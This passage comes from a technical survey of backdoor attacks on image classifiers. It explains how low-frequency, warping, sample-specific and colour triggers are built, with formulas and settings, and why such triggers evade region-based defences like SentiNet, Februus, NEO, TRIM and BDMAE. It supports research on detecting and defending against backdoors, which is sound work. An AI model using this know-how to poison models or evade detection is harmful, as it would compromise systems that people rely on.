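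The method starts from a blank pattern and an ordinary trained classifier. For each image that the classifier does not yet assign to the target class, it computes a small change $\delta$ that would move the image towards that class. It smooths this change with the low-pass filter $g$ and adds the result to the pattern. The asterisk stands for convolution, which slides the filter over the image. The factor $\lambda$ sets the strength, and $\mathcal{M}$ rescales the resulting image to the permitted range of values. The pattern $r$ is the same for every image, though the rescaling can vary a little between images.

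With 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images poisoned, the smooth trigger had an attack success rate of 97.25% and a clean accuracy of 84.54%. Attack success was already around 95% after one pass through the training data, when the model still misclassified more than two thirds of its training images. The frequency detector could also learn to recognise smooth triggers, but less reliably, with an accuracy of 82.49% after additional training on them.

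Later attacks change the coefficients directly. Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Low-Frequency Black-Box Backdoor Attack via Evolutionary Algorithm*, write their trigger as

$$\mathcal{T}^f(x,\delta,\nu) = \mathcal{D}^{-1}\big(\mathcal{D}(x)_\nu + \delta_\nu\big)$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is the cosine transform, $\mathcal{D}^{-1}$ is its inverse, $\nu$ lists the frequencies to change, and $\delta$ gives the amount to add to each. The attack changes only three coefficients, all in the lowest 18.3% of the spectrum. It finds them by simulated annealing, a search that tries random changes and keeps improvements. It tests each candidate on a partly trained substitute model.

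Qiao and colleagues use low frequencies because they carry so much of the picture that small additions are hard to see, because they survive JPEG compression better than high frequencies, and because a low-pass filter does not remove them. The search penalises large changes to the spectrum, since an unusual peak there could expose an attack that no one would notice in the picture.

The trigger depends less on the image than the formula suggests. Because the cosine transform is linear, adding fixed amounts to three coefficients adds one fixed, wavy pattern to the pixels, so every picture receives the same change apart from rounding and clipping.

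In other designs, the change a trigger makes depends on the image. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks Using Data Poisoning in the Frequency Domain* (2022) sets selected frequencies to chosen intensities, so the size of the change depends on how much of each frequency the picture already had. FIBA, an attack discussed in *A Dual Stealthy Backdoor* (2023), mixes the low-frequency components of two images after a Fourier transform, which is closely related to the cosine transform. This resembles blending but leaves out the fine detail of the trigger image.

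Some frequency triggers avoid low frequencies. *Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2021) describes FTrojan, which changes one middle and one high frequency. The method separates the picture's brightness from its colour and alters only the two colour channels, to which human vision is less sensitive. It then divides the picture into blocks of 32 × 32 pixels and changes the same two frequency coefficients in each block, so a large picture contains many copies of the trigger. By default, each coefficient changes by 50 units, which, with the usual scaling of the transform, alters a pixel in those channels by at most about 3 levels out of 255.

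On average, FTrojan had an attack success rate of 98.78% and reduced clean accuracy by 0.56 percentage points. It too adds the same pixel pattern to every picture, and Wang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could print the pattern on a nearly transparent film. They acknowledge that a low-pass filter may erase the high-frequency part, so they combine it with a middle frequency.

### The five families compared

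Under the cosine transform, a uniform shift in red, green and blue changes only the coefficient for the flat pattern in each colour channel, which makes it the lowest-frequency trigger possible. A photo filter that raises contrast strengthens many frequencies that the picture already contains. A warping field is smooth, but it changes pixels mainly along edges, so the changes are probably mostly fine detail. ISSBA's encoder has no training objective for frequency, so its noise can fall anywhere in the spectrum.

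| Family | Spatial spread | Dependence on the image | Frequency content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blended | From a small corner to the whole image, as the attacker chooses | Same pattern and ratio; the change at a pixel depends on its original value | Depends on the pattern; the cartoon blend added high frequencies |
| Warping (WaNet) | Whole image; strongest along edges, absent in flat areas | Same warping field; the pixel changes depend on the content | Probably mostly high, despite the smooth field |
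| Sample-specific (ISSBA) | Whole image | Different noise for each image | No restriction |
| Colour | Whole image | Uniform shift: the same in the chosen colour space. Photo filter: varies with the content | Uniform RGB shift: zero frequency only. Photo filter: many frequencies |
| Low-frequency | Whole image, or the whole of each altered block | Usually one fixed pattern; some versions adapt to the image | Low by design |

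## The case that these triggers leave no region to remove

SentiNet, Februus and NEO all assume that a trigger occupies a limited part of the image. Several designers of whole-image triggers argue that tuning cannot fix a defence built on that assumption. Nguyen and Tran make the strongest version of this argument, saying that Grad-CAM exposes patch triggers because they depend on a small area, but cannot detect WaNet because its warp covers the entire image.

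Li and colleagues divide the assumption into two conditions. A trigger must be compact and large enough for a saliency map to pick it out, and it must be the same across images for the defender to confirm it. The noise in their attack, ISSBA, meets neither condition.

The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* takes a milder position, reporting that blended, distributed, transformation-based and sample-specific triggers often bypass patch detectors because these detectors expect a local, reusable trigger. According to the survey, warping and frequency attacks hide the signal in global properties of the image, such as its geometry or frequency bands. The survey is not wholly consistent, since it also cites Februus among the purification methods that might neutralise invisible triggers.

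If every part of a triggered picture adds a little to the target class's score, cutting out a small region leaves most of those contributions in place, and cutting out a large one destroys the object that the model has to recognise. The argument depends on where the contributions lie and has little to do with how faint the trigger is. A short derivation makes this precise for one common type of network.

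### How a class score divides among the cells of a Grad-CAM map

Many networks end with global average pooling and a linear layer. The pooling replaces each feature map in the last convolutional layer with its mean, and the linear layer computes a weighted sum of these means and adds a constant, the bias. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) gives ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet as examples. Li and colleagues used ResNet-18 in their main experiments, and Nguyen and Tran used it or a close variant on all three of their colour datasets.

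Let $u_k^c$ be the weight that connects feature map $k$ to class $c$, and let $b^c$ be the bias. With $Z$ cells in each feature map, the class score is

$$y^c = b^c + \sum_k u_k^c \left( \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{p=1}^{Z} A^k(p) \right)$$

Raising one cell of map $k$ by a small amount raises the mean by only $1/Z$ of that amount, so the gradient is $u_k^c/Z$ in every cell. Grad-CAM averages these gradients to get its weight for the map. Because they are all equal, the average is also $u_k^c/Z$. Before ReLU, the value of the Grad-CAM map at cell $p$ is therefore

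$$H^c(p) = \sum_k \frac{u_k^c}{Z} A^k(p)$$

Adding up all the cells gives back the first formula without the bias:

$$\sum_{p=1}^{Z} H^c(p) = y^c - b^c$$

Each cell's value is its exact contribution to the class score, and these contributions add up to the score minus the bias. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015) introduced this method, class activation mapping, for tracing a score back to positions in the image. Selvaraju and colleagues proved that Grad-CAM produces the same map for these networks, apart from a constant factor that disappears when the heatmap is rescaled.

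If a trigger adds evidence in every cell, a map that accurately shows how the network reached its score will be spread out rather than have a single sharp peak. ReLU does not change this, because it only sets negative cells to zero.

Replacing Grad-CAM with HiResCAM, which skips the averaging step, makes no difference here. Draelos and Carin prove that the two methods give identical maps at the last convolutional layer of a network that ends in pooling and a linear layer. If the network has a single linear layer but no pooling, only HiResCAM's map is certain to add up to the score minus the bias, and Grad-CAM can highlight places the network did not use. In one of their chest scans, Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and body wall for a lung abnormality, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

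Grad-CAM's errors also tend to enlarge the highlighted area. Draelos and Carin showed crowd workers 250 pairs of Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps from a ResNet variant without pooling. For most classes, the workers more often judged the Grad-CAM map larger. For dogs, 71% of answers chose Grad-CAM and 14% chose HiResCAM. A diffuse Grad-CAM map is therefore good evidence of a diffuse trigger in an ordinary ResNet, but weaker evidence in a network such as VGG-16, which ends in several linear layers.

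### An example with 49 cells

This example uses invented scores and the 7 × 7 grid that a ResNet produces for an image 224 pixels wide. Suppose all biases are zero, the object gives its true class a score of 10, and the trigger gives the target class a score of 24.5. Suppose also that removing a cell deletes only the target evidence in that cell. The model then predicts the true class once less than 10 units of target evidence remain.

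Removing one cell is enough if a patch puts all 24.5 units into it. If a whole-image trigger instead puts 0.5 units into each of the 49 cells, removing 29 cells leaves 20 × 0.5 = 10 units, which is a tie. The defence has to remove 30 cells, or 61% of the image, to bring the target score down to 9.5. The table adds intermediate cases, each with the same total evidence divided equally.

| Cells that hold the evidence | Evidence per cell | Cells to remove | Share of the image |
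|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.5 | 1 | 2% |
| 4 | 6.1 | 3 | 6% |
| 12 | 2.0 | 8 | 16% |
| 25 | 0.98 | 15 | 31% |
| 49 | 0.5 | 30 | 61% |

Even the figure of 30 cells is optimistic, because it assumes that the true class keeps its full score. Suppose the object's 10 units lie in 14 cells near the centre and the other 35 cells are background. A defender who knew where the object was could remove 30 background cells, and the true class would then lead the target by 10 to 9.5. But the map for the target class has the same value everywhere, so the defender cannot use it to find the background. Removing 30 cells at random also removes about 61% of the object on average, leaving the true class with about 3.9 units against 9.5 for the target. Random removal shrinks both scores in the same proportion, so on average the target class stays ahead however many cells the defence removes.

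In *Towards Effective and Robust Neural Trojan Defenses via Input Filtering*, Do, Harikumar and colleagues (2022) found a trade-off of this kind when they tested a reimplementation of Februus with different mask sizes. Smaller masks preserved clean accuracy but left more attacks working.

### The mask covers the object or the whole picture

A nearly flat saliency map makes a poor mask. Suppose the cells for the target class range from 0.45 to 0.55. SentiNet keeps everything above 15% of the maximum, about 0.08 here, so its mask covers the entire picture. Februus rescales the map to run from 0 to 1. If the lowest cell becomes 0 and the highest 1, small accidental differences between cells determine which part of the picture the defence removes.

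Subtracting the masks of other classes does not help SentiNet here, because it removes the areas that support those classes, probably including the real object, and leaves mostly background. SentiNet also tests the original mask without subtraction. That mask covers the whole image, so pasting the masked region onto a clean image replaces the clean image with the triggered one, and the network always predicts the target class. The control version covers the whole image with noise, which should lower the network's confidence. SentiNet associates many changed predictions and low confidence with a large harmless region, so it may not flag the image.

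The problem begins with large, partly transparent patches, which evaded SentiNet once they covered more than about 35% of the image. Chou and colleagues question whether something so large is still an attack in the usual sense, since a big enough picture of a real toaster would also make the network output "toaster". This is a reasonable limit for a detector that looks for unusually influential small regions. It is less useful to the owner of a backdoored model, because a tint or a warp that changes the prediction is an attack however much of the picture it covers.

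The saliency map for a whole-image trigger may be concentrated on the object instead of spread evenly, which can be just as unhelpful for placing a mask. Nguyen and Tran published Grad-CAM heatmaps of warped images for the target class, and these resemble the heatmaps of clean models. This is probably because a warp changes pixels mostly along edges, and in a close-up photograph many of the strong edges belong to the object. If Februus masks the region highlighted by such a map, it removes part of the object and leaves the warp in place everywhere else.

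NEO doesn't use saliency maps, but its blocker is too small to disable these triggers. A square covering 10% of the image hides about five of the 49 cells in the example, or 2.5 units of evidence. The other 22 units keep the target class well ahead, so the prediction stays the same wherever the square is placed, and NEO has no candidate region to confirm.

*TrojanZoo* (2020), a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, compared patches 3 and 6 pixels wide and found that NEO consistently detected more of the larger ones at the same transparency, so NEO does not simply get worse as triggers grow. Its detection rate was still below 30% for most attacks at a 5% false positive rate. All of these triggers were small patches, which a blocker can cover. The argument about whole-image triggers applies once the blocker can no longer hide enough of the trigger to change the prediction.

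### The pasted region does not carry the trigger to other images

Even if the search returned a region of a whole-image trigger, pasting that region onto clean images might not confirm the trigger, because the region contains too little of it. Five cells from the example would add 2.5 units of target evidence to a clean image that has 10 units for its own class. Few predictions would change, so the defence would classify the region as harmless.

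Sample-specific triggers add another obstacle because noise that works on one image may fail on another. When Li and colleagues swapped the entire noise pattern between images, attack success fell from 99.5% to 23.3% on ImageNet, but only from 100% to 98.1% on faces.

Li and colleagues aligned and centred every face, which may have contributed to the high figure for faces. Noise that fitted one person's eyes or mouth would also roughly fit the next person's. For these faces, the case against pasting can rest only on the small size of the region, but the swap test did not measure the effect of transferring only part of the noise.

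A warp fails to transfer for a different reason. Pasting a region copies some displaced content from the old picture but doesn't displace anything in the new one. Nguyen and Tran found a related effect with STRIP, a defence that mixes an input image with clean ones and raises an alarm if the prediction stays the same. Mixing disrupted the warp, so the predictions varied about as much as they do for a clean model, and STRIP did not detect the attack.

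Do and colleagues also failed to reconstruct the sample-specific triggers of the Input-Aware Attack, which gives each image its own mask and pattern, using only clean images and the backdoored model. They tried three methods: optimising a mask and pattern separately for each image, training a network to generate them, and training another network to produce the whole triggered image. These failures do not prove that recovery is impossible, but they led Do and colleagues to filter the whole input without trying to find the trigger.

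### Inpainting can put the trigger back

Februus can repair a stop sign after cutting out a sticker because the red paint around the hole has no trigger in it. A whole-image trigger also covers the area around the hole. How much this matters depends on whether the trigger's appearance inside the hole can be predicted from that area.

The pixels around a removed region reveal nearly everything about a colour filter. Suppose a trigger adds 10 to the red value of every pixel, and Februus removes a piece of wall whose original red value was 120. The wall around the hole now has a value of 130, so an inpainter that matches its surroundings will fill the hole with about 130. A fill of 120 would restore the original wall but leave a visible patch, the kind of flaw the generator learned to avoid by training against the discriminators. A closer match to the picture therefore restores the trigger more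 faithfully. In the 49-cell example, good inpainting would return roughly 0.5 units of target evidence to every cell it filled, and the target score would climb back towards 24.5.

NEO has a similar problem because it gives its blocker the picture's dominant colour. In a tinted photograph that colour is tinted too, so the blocker may carry the trigger it is supposed to hide. If the hole is small, a low-frequency trigger probably behaves much like a tint in both defences, because its brightness changes so gradually that the pixels around the hole nearly determine the pattern inside it.

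Warps differ in that inpainting should weaken them inside the hole. The surrounding pixels don't directly show how far the missing content had moved, and Februus trains its inpainter on clean images, so the inpainter will tend to fill the hole with normal shapes. It may continue a displaced line from the edge of the hole, which would preserve some of the warp near the border, but it can't reproduce the exact displacements further in. The warp remains intact outside the hole, which is 75% of the image if Februus removes 25%.

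ISSBA's noise is likely to resemble the warp in this respect, because an inpainter trained on clean images has not learned to generate the encoder's pattern for a particular picture. These predictions follow from how the inpainter works. The published Februus results do not test them, because Doan and colleagues excluded filters and other transformations from their threat model.

### Limits of the argument

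The derivation concerns the cells of the last convolutional layer, and each cell can depend on pixels outside the square directly beneath it, because every layer widens the area that can influence a value. Counting through the layers of ResNet-18 shows that a cell in the last grid can depend on a square 435 pixels wide, almost twice the width of a 224-pixel image. Pixels near the centre of that square usually have the most influence, but those further away can still matter.

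A trigger that changes pixels evenly across the whole picture could produce strong evidence in only a few cells, and a small patch could affect many. Removing pixels in one place can also change cells elsewhere, whereas the 49-cell example assumes that the defence can delete each cell's evidence separately. Using an earlier layer would tie each cell to a smaller area of the image, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM got steadily worse at locating objects in earlier layers, which respond mainly to local features.

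The other weakness is that the class score is linear in the last layer's features but not in the trigger. If the model were linear in the pixels, a given noise pattern would add the same amount to the target score in every picture. The steep drop on ImageNet in Li and colleagues' swap test suggests that the effect of the noise depends heavily on the picture.

Nonlinearity could help a defender. In WaNet models, the backdoor usually doesn't activate when random displacements are added to the attacker's warp, even though the image still contains the original warping field. If a backdoor needs such a close match, spoiling part of the trigger could weaken it more than the example predicts, and a defence might succeed after removing much less than 61% of the image.

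It could also help the attacker. As Nguyen and Tran increased the strength of the warp, attack success rose and then stayed near 100%. The success rate can't exceed 100%, so the plateau doesn't show whether the target score stopped growing, but a trigger may well supply more evidence than the attack needs. If the trigger in the example added 1 unit per cell instead of 0.5, the defence would have to remove 40 cells, or 82% of the image. Which of these effects is larger depends on how much of the trigger a trained model uses, and that can't be worked out from the algebra.

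## The case that a better search would find the region

The 49-cell example rules out small cuts only if the model responds to the trigger's total strength. If a backdoor stops working once part of its trigger is spoiled, removing a modest region might be enough, provided the defender can find it. Grad-CAM is poorly suited to finding it because its grid is coarse and it estimates importance from gradients without changing the image. A compromised model's saliency maps can also mislead, because the attacker who trained the model has influenced them. A defence can instead test regions directly, by removing a piece of the image and checking whether the predicted class changes. On this view, the failures of defences guided by Grad-CAM are weak evidence against region searches in general.

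The choice of map matters even for ordinary patches. In *Mask and Restore*, Sun, Pang and colleagues (2023) ran Februus on the same backdoored models with two newer variants of Grad-CAM, XGrad-CAM and Grad-CAM++. On German road signs, using Grad-CAM++ instead of XGrad-CAM reduced attack success after the defence from 38.0% to 14.6% and raised recovery accuracy from 50.9% to 73.9%.

In *Evolutionary Trigger Detection and Lightweight Model Repair Based Backdoor Defense*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2024) use Grad-CAM only to find a rough starting area. They then search that area for the smallest influential region using an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly combines and improves a set of candidate solutions. They object that Februus must set a threshold without knowing the trigger's size, and that NEO's random search is imprecise.

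However, Zhou and colleagues tested their search only on patch triggers. They consider these the greater physical risk because a camera's distance, angle and lighting can destroy a faint trigger. But Nguyen and Tran's warp, a whole-image trigger, usually survived being photographed from a screen.

### How TRIM searches an image

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Beyond Small Patches*, make a broader claim for their defence, TRIM, which they tested on blended, distributed and sample-specific triggers as well as patches. TRIM uses no saliency map and needs only the model's predictions. It handles each image in five steps:

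1. The Segment Anything Model, a general-purpose network that outlines objects and their parts, divides the image into segments. TRIM first enlarges CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 224 pixels wide to give this network enough detail. It then discards very small segments and merges those that overlap heavily.
2. TRIM skips any segment that covers more than 25% of the image, since a segment that large is probably the main object or the background.
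3. It inpaints the remaining segments one at a time, each in a separate copy of the image. For small images it uses Telea's algorithm, which fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of nearby known pixels. For larger ones it uses Stable Diffusion, an image generator that invents plausible content.
4. It runs the classifier on each copy and flags the segment if the predicted class differs from the original prediction.
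5. It combines the flagged segments into one mask, inpaints the original image over that mask and takes the model's new prediction as the answer.

TRIM also stores a numerical description of every segment it has tested, and reuses the earlier result when a new segment closely resembles a stored one. After 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, it inpainted only 10.23% of the candidate segments. This saves a lot of time on larger images, where each Stable Diffusion reconstruction takes about 5.87 seconds.

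These are the results on CIFAR-10:

| Trigger | Attack success, before → after | Clean accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Single patch (BadNets) | 97.17% → 3.30% | 91.29% → 87.22% |
| Blended | 100% → 6.13% | 90.98% → 87.87% |
| Two separate triggers | 91.56% → 3.45% | 89.73% → 84.13% |
| Distributed (several separate pieces) | 88.21% → 2.03% | 86.45% → 84.56% |
| Input-aware (different for each image) | 98.12% → 16.34% | 90.56% → 86.03% |

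The distributed trigger gives some reason to think a better search would work. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy explain that removing some of its pieces can weaken the trigger enough to change the prediction, so TRIM doesn't have to find every piece at once.

They also note that if one trigger dominates the prediction, removing a weaker one changes nothing, so TRIM doesn't flag it. By the same logic, if each of two triggers is strong enough to keep the prediction on the target class on its own, removing either one changes nothing, and TRIM misses both. For a whole-image trigger, removing one segment may break the attack if the model needs most of the pattern, but if any large part of the pattern is enough, testing the segments one by one will find nothing.

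### Which Blended trigger did TRIM remove?

The Blended result would settle much of this if the trigger covered the whole image, but that is doubtful. The caption of the main results table, which includes the Blended attack, specifies "3×3-pixel triggers", which would cover less than 1% of a CIFAR-10 image. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy cite Chen and colleagues for the attack, but they blended patterns both across whole photographs and into the area of a pair of glasses. Neither the main text nor the appendix of *Beyond Small Patches* specifies how the Blended trigger was built. The appendix adds Blended results for four more datasets, with attack success after the defence between 3.43% and 10.08%, but its pictures of TRIM applied to backdoored models show only patches.

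The attack's name does not settle the question either. Sun and colleagues also report results for a "Blended" attack, and their trigger is a faint patch of noise in the lower right corner.

However, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy left Blended out when they repeated their tests with larger triggers, 7 pixels wide. That would make sense if their Blended pattern already filled the image and had no size to vary.

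The 25% limit makes a whole-image trigger hard to catch if the model responds to its total strength. In the 49-cell example, the largest segment that TRIM would test covers 12 cells. Removing it reduces the target class from 24.5 units to 18.5, which is still above the true class's maximum of 10. Removing any segment therefore leaves the prediction unchanged, so TRIM flags nothing and returns the image unaltered. A drop from 100% to 6.13% means either that the trigger was local or the backdoor required far more of the pattern to be intact than the example assumes.

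A defender also cannot simply lift the limit on segment size. On CIFAR-10, attack success after the defence was about 2% with a limit of 20% or 30% of the image, but 8.5% when TRIM could test segments of any size. A second test used a subset of ImageNet and a trigger patch 24 pixels wide, which is small enough to cut out. One setting controls how many candidate regions TRIM repairs. When Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy raised it from 0.15 to 0.75, clean accuracy fell from 78.5% to 37.4% and attack success rose from 3.6% to 12.4%. Removing more of the image damaged the evidence for the true class faster than it disabled the trigger.

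It is also unclear how many Blended images received their true class, because the main comparison reports attack success and clean accuracy but not recovery accuracy. An untargeted version of the attack, in which any wrong class counts as a success for the attacker, comes closer to measuring recovery. TRIM reduced the success rate of that version from 80.13% to 6.93% on CIFAR-10, but clean accuracy in the same test was 85.76%. The model would then have made errors on 6.93% of triggered images and 14.24% of clean ones, so the two figures probably do not count errors over comparable sets of images.

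The input-aware result is easier to interpret. According to *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024), these triggers usually make minor, localised changes to pixels, although they can affect the whole image. Sun and colleagues describe them as irregular coloured curves or shapes, often in several fragments. The 16.34% that remained after TRIM is therefore mainly evidence about scattered local triggers that differ from image to image. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy suggest that such triggers rarely match a stored segment and are harder to isolate.

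They did not test WaNet, ISSBA, colour shifts or low-frequency patterns. Inpainting tends to put a colour shift back, and the formula that TRIM uses for small images shows this directly. Suppose the trigger adds the same amount $t$ to every pixel. Telea's algorithm fills the pixel at position $p$ from its neighbours $q$, with weights $w$:

$$\hat{x}(p)=\frac{\sum_q w(p,q)\,\big(x(q)+t\big)}{\sum_q w(p,q)}=\frac{\sum_q w(p,q)\,x(q)}{\sum_q w(p,q)}+t$$

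The filled pixel has the value it would have had in the clean picture, plus $t$, so each repaired copy has the same tint as the original, apart from rounding and clipping. If the prediction changes, it is because the segment contained part of the object, and TRIM would wrongly flag that segment.

### How BDMAE scores each part of an image

TRIM hides one segment at a time, whereas BDMAE, a defence by Sun and colleagues, hides most of the picture at once. It uses a masked autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct photographs with most of their content missing. The network divides an image into 14 × 14 = 196 square patches, called tokens, and can restore the general content with 75% of them hidden. It is unlikely to recreate a hidden sticker, because the sticker is unrelated to the rest of the scene.

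BDMAE draws many random masks, each hiding 75% of the tokens, and restores the picture from what remains. It then gives every token two scores. The image-based score uses SSIM, a standard measure of structural similarity, to compare the original picture with a composite made only of restored tokens. Tokens that look very different after restoration get a high score.

The label-based score depends on the classifier's predictions. Let $m_n$ be the $n$-th of $N$ masks, with a 1 for each hidden token and a 0 for each visible one. Let $\hat{y}$ be the original prediction and $\hat{y}_n$ the prediction for the restored picture. The score is

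$$S^{(l)} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} m_n \cdot \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_n \neq \hat{y}]$$

The last factor is 1 if the prediction changed and 0 otherwise, so a token's score is the share of all masks that hid the token and changed the prediction.

Suppose a sticker fits in one token, and the prediction changes exactly when a mask hides the sticker. The sticker's token then scores about 0.75, because 75% of the masks hide it. Any other token scores about 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.56, the share of masks that hide both it and the sticker. The sticker's token scores only somewhat higher than the others, and real scores are noisy.

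BDMAE therefore refines both sets of scores. It repeatedly selects half of the highest-scoring tokens, favouring high scores and tokens next to those already selected, because triggers are usually continuous. If hiding the selected half changes the prediction, BDMAE raises that half's scores and lowers those of the other half; otherwise it does the opposite. After ten rounds the contrast in the scores is much clearer. BDMAE then averages the two sets of scores, applies several thresholds and blends the resulting restorations into one picture. It raises the thresholds if necessary so that the highlighted tokens cover at most 25% of the image, much like TRIM's limit on segments.

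This is a better search than covering random spots with a small blocker. On CIFAR-10, the smaller of two autoencoders gave an average recovery accuracy of 90.8% over several kinds of patch, and clean accuracy fell only from 93.3% to 92.5%. Clean accuracy fell further on 100 classes from ImageNet, from 82.3% to 59.0% with the smaller autoencoder and to 69.5% with the larger one.

BDMAE also coped fairly well with input-aware triggers, reducing attack success on CIFAR-10 from 98.4% to 10.5% with the smaller autoencoder. In one picture of a dog, the trigger included a red line and a blue line. BDMAE removed the red line but not the blue one, and the model still classified the picture correctly. A search can evidently succeed without removing the whole trigger if it finds the part the model depends on.

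This scoring method does little to distinguish one token from another when the trigger covers the whole image. Suppose the trigger is fine noise that the autoencoder never recreates, and hiding any 75% of it disables the backdoor. Every mask then changes the prediction, so every token scores about 0.75. If the trigger is a tint, the autoencoder can probably infer it from the visible tokens and restore it. No mask then changes the prediction by removing the trigger, and every token scores close to zero. With the noise, far more than a quarter of the tokens may pass the starting thresholds. BDMAE then raises the thresholds until the 25% limit is met, so accidental differences in score largely decide which tokens it repairs. With the tint, few or no tokens are likely to pass, so BDMAE leaves most or all of the image unchanged.

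Sun and colleagues restrict BDMAE to local triggers. For triggers that cover the entire image, they suggest transforming the whole image before the search begins.

Another approach is to train or design a method to outline triggers directly. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy discuss Backdoor Trigger Segmentation, which Dizhan Xue and colleagues published in 2026 to localise diverse triggers. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy contrast such methods with TRIM, which also checks which regions cause the prediction and repairs them. Accurately localising a warp or a colour filter would be of little use to a region-repair defence, because the trigger covers nearly the whole picture.

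### Searching by frequency

A trigger that covers every pixel can still be small in another representation of the image, such as its frequencies. Qiao and colleagues' low-frequency attack changes only three coefficients of the cosine transform. A uniform shift in red, green and blue changes only one coefficient per colour channel, the one proportional to the channel's average value. A defender who searched frequencies instead of pixel positions would need to find only a few coefficients.

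The colour shift is the most favourable example. Let $\bar{x}$ be the average of a channel in the clean picture. The trigger adds $t$ to every pixel, so it adds $t$ to the average as well, and subtracting the new average removes it:

$$(x+t) - (\bar{x}+t) = x - \bar{x}$$

This works for any value of $t$, so the defender doesn't need to know the trigger. The result is exact except where colours reached the limit of their range. The picture also loses its own average colour, which the defender could replace with a standard average, but accuracy would then depend on how much the classifier relies on overall colour and brightness.

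Other triggers are harder to isolate by frequency. A defender who knew Qiao and colleagues' three coefficients could replace them with typical values, but an attacker can choose them from anywhere in the lowest 18.3% of the spectrum. Deleting that whole band would remove most of what makes the picture recognisable. A warp moves existing content around, so the coefficients it changes depend on the picture, and no fixed set of frequencies contains it.

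High frequencies are easier to do without, and blurring is a simple way to remove them. The loss of accuracy varies with the dataset. In Sun and colleagues' tests, strong blurring reduced clean accuracy from 93.3% to 63.6% on CIFAR-10, but only from 98.5% to 97.7% on German road signs. Weak blurring reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy only to 91.5%. Blurring would not help against a low-frequency trigger.

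The defender also has to choose the right description before starting. Methods for reconstructing triggers from a backdoored model face the same difficulty. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, say that earlier methods fail on unfamiliar triggers because their built-in assumptions and constraints suit only particular attacks. A search among frequencies would likewise suit triggers that alter frequencies, but it might miss one that bends the image.

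### A direction in the model's activations

The trigger also leaves traces in the model's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) looked for such traces in models that had learned a range of backdoors, including WaNet, the sample-specific attack of Li and colleagues, and a Hello Kitty picture blended across the whole image.

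A vision transformer divides a picture into square patches and represents each one as a list of numbers, again called a token. An additional token, known as CLS, collects information from the others for the final prediction. To find the trace of a trigger in layer $l$, Karayalçin and colleagues take pairs consisting of a clean image and the same image with the trigger, and average the differences in their activations:

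$$r^l = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\tilde{x}_i^{\,l} - x_i^{\,l}\right)$$

Here $x_i^l$ and $\tilde{x}_i^l$ are the activations for the clean and triggered images, and $n$ is the number of pairs. The result is a direction in activation space. To test whether the backdoor depends on this direction, the researchers added it to the activations of clean images and subtracted it from those of triggered images, at one layer of the network. They averaged the results over 33 models whose attack success was at least 90%. Adding the direction across all tokens sent 93.7% of clean images to the target class, and subtracting it returned 53.8% of triggered images to their true class.

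Removing the direction from the model's weights worked better. For each weight matrix $W$ that writes into the stream of activations, the new matrix is

$$W_{\text{new}} = W - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{T}W$$

where $\hat{r}$ is the direction from the most representative layer, scaled to length 1. The second term is the part of the layer's output that points along $\hat{r}$. If the direction were (1, 0) and a layer's output were (3, 5), the new output would be (0, 5). Average attack success fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. The edit removed almost every backdoor, the exception being the blended attack on CIFAR-100. Recovery accuracy was 64.7%, lower than clean accuracy, and the researchers attribute at least part of the gap to the distortion that the trigger still causes in the picture.

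So a trigger that occupies the whole image can correspond to one direction in the model. But calculating that direction requires pairs of clean and triggered images, which a defender can't produce without knowing the trigger. Karayalçin and colleagues present the edit as an experiment on how backdoors work, and explicitly not as a defence. They also had to leave out low-frequency triggers, because attack success on the available vision transformers was always below 5%.

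Karayalçin and colleagues' layer-by-layer results help explain why searching among pixels is so hard. Information about WaNet and sample-specific triggers reached the CLS token in earlier layers than information about fixed patterns did. They say this is because WaNet and sample-specific triggers cause small disturbances that the model can detect in each token separately. If that is right, hiding a few tokens leaves plenty of others that still reveal the trigger. This explanation also fits the idea that the evidence is spread across the whole grid, at least in vision transformers.

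The same paper describes a way to detect some backdoors without any images. The final layer has a list of weights $c_i$ for each class $i$, which determines how activations contribute to that class's score. The detector multiplies $c_i$ by the weight matrices of the first few layers and adds up evidence from every product above a threshold $t$. A high total $s_i$ suggests a shortcut from early layers to class $i$. The detector then checks whether the highest total stands out from the rest:

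$$Z = \frac{s_{\text{top}} - s_{\text{second}}}{\max\big(\text{standard deviation of all totals except } s_{\text{top}},\ t\big)}$$

A $Z$ above 3 marks the model as backdoored. For example, if the two highest totals were 40 and 10 and the standard deviation were 5, $Z$ would be 6. The check takes about a minute per model. It identified the correct target class of WaNet models across many combinations of threshold and number of layers. It also easily detected BPP, an attack that reduces the precision of an image's colours. Results for the sample-specific attack were often borderline, and the method did not work at all for patch triggers such as TrojanNN. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker with full control over training could evade it fairly easily.

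The detector therefore works best on some of the triggers that are hardest to find among pixels. However, it identifies only a suspect model and its target class, and does not show what to remove from a particular image.

Whether finding a frequency or a direction counts as locating a region depends on what the defender wants to do with it. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) defines a "backdoor region" as a set of internal feature vectors associated with the target class, and shows how different triggers could lead into the same one. Both warps and stickers can have such a region, and finding it might also protect against unseen triggers. But the region is not an area of the image, so Februus and TRIM would have nothing to inpaint. Editing the weights repairs the model but leaves the trigger in the image. Removing a frequency is a form of whole-image cleaning, because it changes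 pixels everywhere.

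## The case for cleaning the whole image instead

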